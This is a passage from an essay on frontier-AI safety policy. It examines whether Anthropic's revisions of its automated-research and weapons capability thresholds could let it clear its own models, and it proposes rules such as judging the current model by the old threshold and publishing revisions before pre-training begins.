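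The November determination is better evidence, and it favours Anthropic. If Anthropic had rewritten the threshold to avoid meeting it, it would hardly have announced four months later that the threshold had been met. Anthropic also kept the words "observe or expect" in both revisions. Without "or expect", it could have waited to declare the threshold met until the acceleration showed up in released models.

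But the determination doesn't show whether the July revision delayed the finding. Anthropic may have passed the April threshold in the summer and the July one only in November. If so, it released several models in between without the stronger outside review of its reports that the April text might have required. By November, it was also easier for Anthropic to announce that it had met the threshold, because doing so no longer required a pause. The sequence is modest evidence of Anthropic's good faith, but it gives a reader with strong doubts little reason to drop them.

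### When the new model is the best evidence

Developers have a strong objection to settling thresholds in advance. Nobody can measure what a capability does until some model has it, so the first model near a threshold often provides the best evidence that the threshold is in the wrong place. A developer that had to ignore everything it learned from its newest model would keep thresholds it had good reason to think were wrong.

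The objection is sound, but it only shows that developers should use this evidence in a revision, not that they must apply the revision to the model the evidence came from. Statisticians routinely find a pattern in one set of data and check it on another, because a pattern found by searching a set of data will always fit that data.

A developer could do something similar with a single model by giving half of the tests to the team that revises the threshold and keeping the other half sealed. The team would publish the new wording and the results that would count as crossing the threshold, and an outside evaluator would then open the sealed half. This guards against fitting the threshold to chance patterns in one set of results. The protection is weaker if both halves measure much the same thing, because a team that has seen one half can then guess the other.

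### The old threshold for this model, the new one for the next

A simpler compromise is to judge the current model by the old threshold and apply the new threshold from the next model on. The developer can learn from the current model but can't use what it learns to clear that model. Under this rule, Anthropic would have judged Opus 4.8 by the weapons threshold that was in force until May 26.

The price is that some safeguards stay in place longer than they should. In the invented example, filters cost nine lives a year by delaying medical research, and dropping them when the danger is real costs a net 891. Suppose new evidence has lowered the developer's estimate of the chance of danger to 0.5%, which is below the 1% cutoff, and the next model is six months away. If the estimate is right, waiting costs

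*½ × (0.995 × 9 − 0.005 × 891) = 2.25 lives*

on average. But suppose the developer's wish to release the model has distorted its estimate, and the chance is really 5%. Dropping the filters now would then cost

*½ × (0.05 × 891 − 0.95 × 9) = 18 lives*

Waiting is the better choice if the chance of such a distortion is more than one in nine (2.25 ÷ 20.25), and it could easily be higher given how much a release is worth to a company. But if the filters lead to 90 deaths a year, dropping them saves lives whether the chance of danger is 0.5% or 5%, so waiting only does harm. The developer should then be able to make an exception, once outside reviewers have checked its estimate of those deaths.

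The rule also needs to define "the next model", because new versions can follow each other quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. Companies keep training models they have already built, so a developer could finish another round of training, give the result a new number and apply the looser threshold within days. To prevent this, the new wording should apply only to models whose pre-training begins after the developer publishes that wording. If a company trains one model continuously, with no clear starting point, the rule would have to use a fixed delay instead, such as six months.

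A company may already know a lot about its next model when it revises a threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that during prerelease testing the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Anthropic's staff therefore knew a good deal about the models before the public did. Companies also forecast results for models that don't exist yet. Zinner reports that METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that redactions kept it from communicating. If a company can forecast well enough to declare a threshold met, it can also set a new threshold just above the level it expects its next model to reach.

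No waiting period fully solves this. An evaluator with access to the company's records could at least list the scores and forecasts that existed on the day of the revision, and publish the list once it was no longer commercially sensitive. METR may have enough access at Anthropic to do this.

A threshold based on the pace of progress doesn't fit the rule, because it isn't about any one model. Anthropic could instead tie each wording of the automated-research threshold to a reporting period. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a revision made in July would first apply to the period after the August report.

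Following the rule would be dangerous if the developer discovered that its threshold was too high. Suppose a trial shows that a model well below the threshold can already help beginners make a weapon. If the developer judged that model by the old threshold, it would release the model without filters, which would defeat the rule's safety purpose. A lower threshold should therefore apply at once, including to models already on sale.

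Some revisions, such as the weapons revision, raise a threshold for one kind of model and lower it for another. The developer should then judge the current model by both the old and new versions and apply the safeguards if it crosses either. The same approach works when the old text has two plausible meanings. In April, Anthropic could have assessed Mythos Preview under both the productivity and the capabilities readings of its old threshold, and treated the threshold as crossed if the model met either one.

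Anthropic will soon have a chance to follow such a rule. It is reportedly considering another policy update, and it has postponed pre-training its next generation of models until January. If it changes the automated-research threshold again, it should publish the new wording before that training starts, and the change should not undo the November determination.
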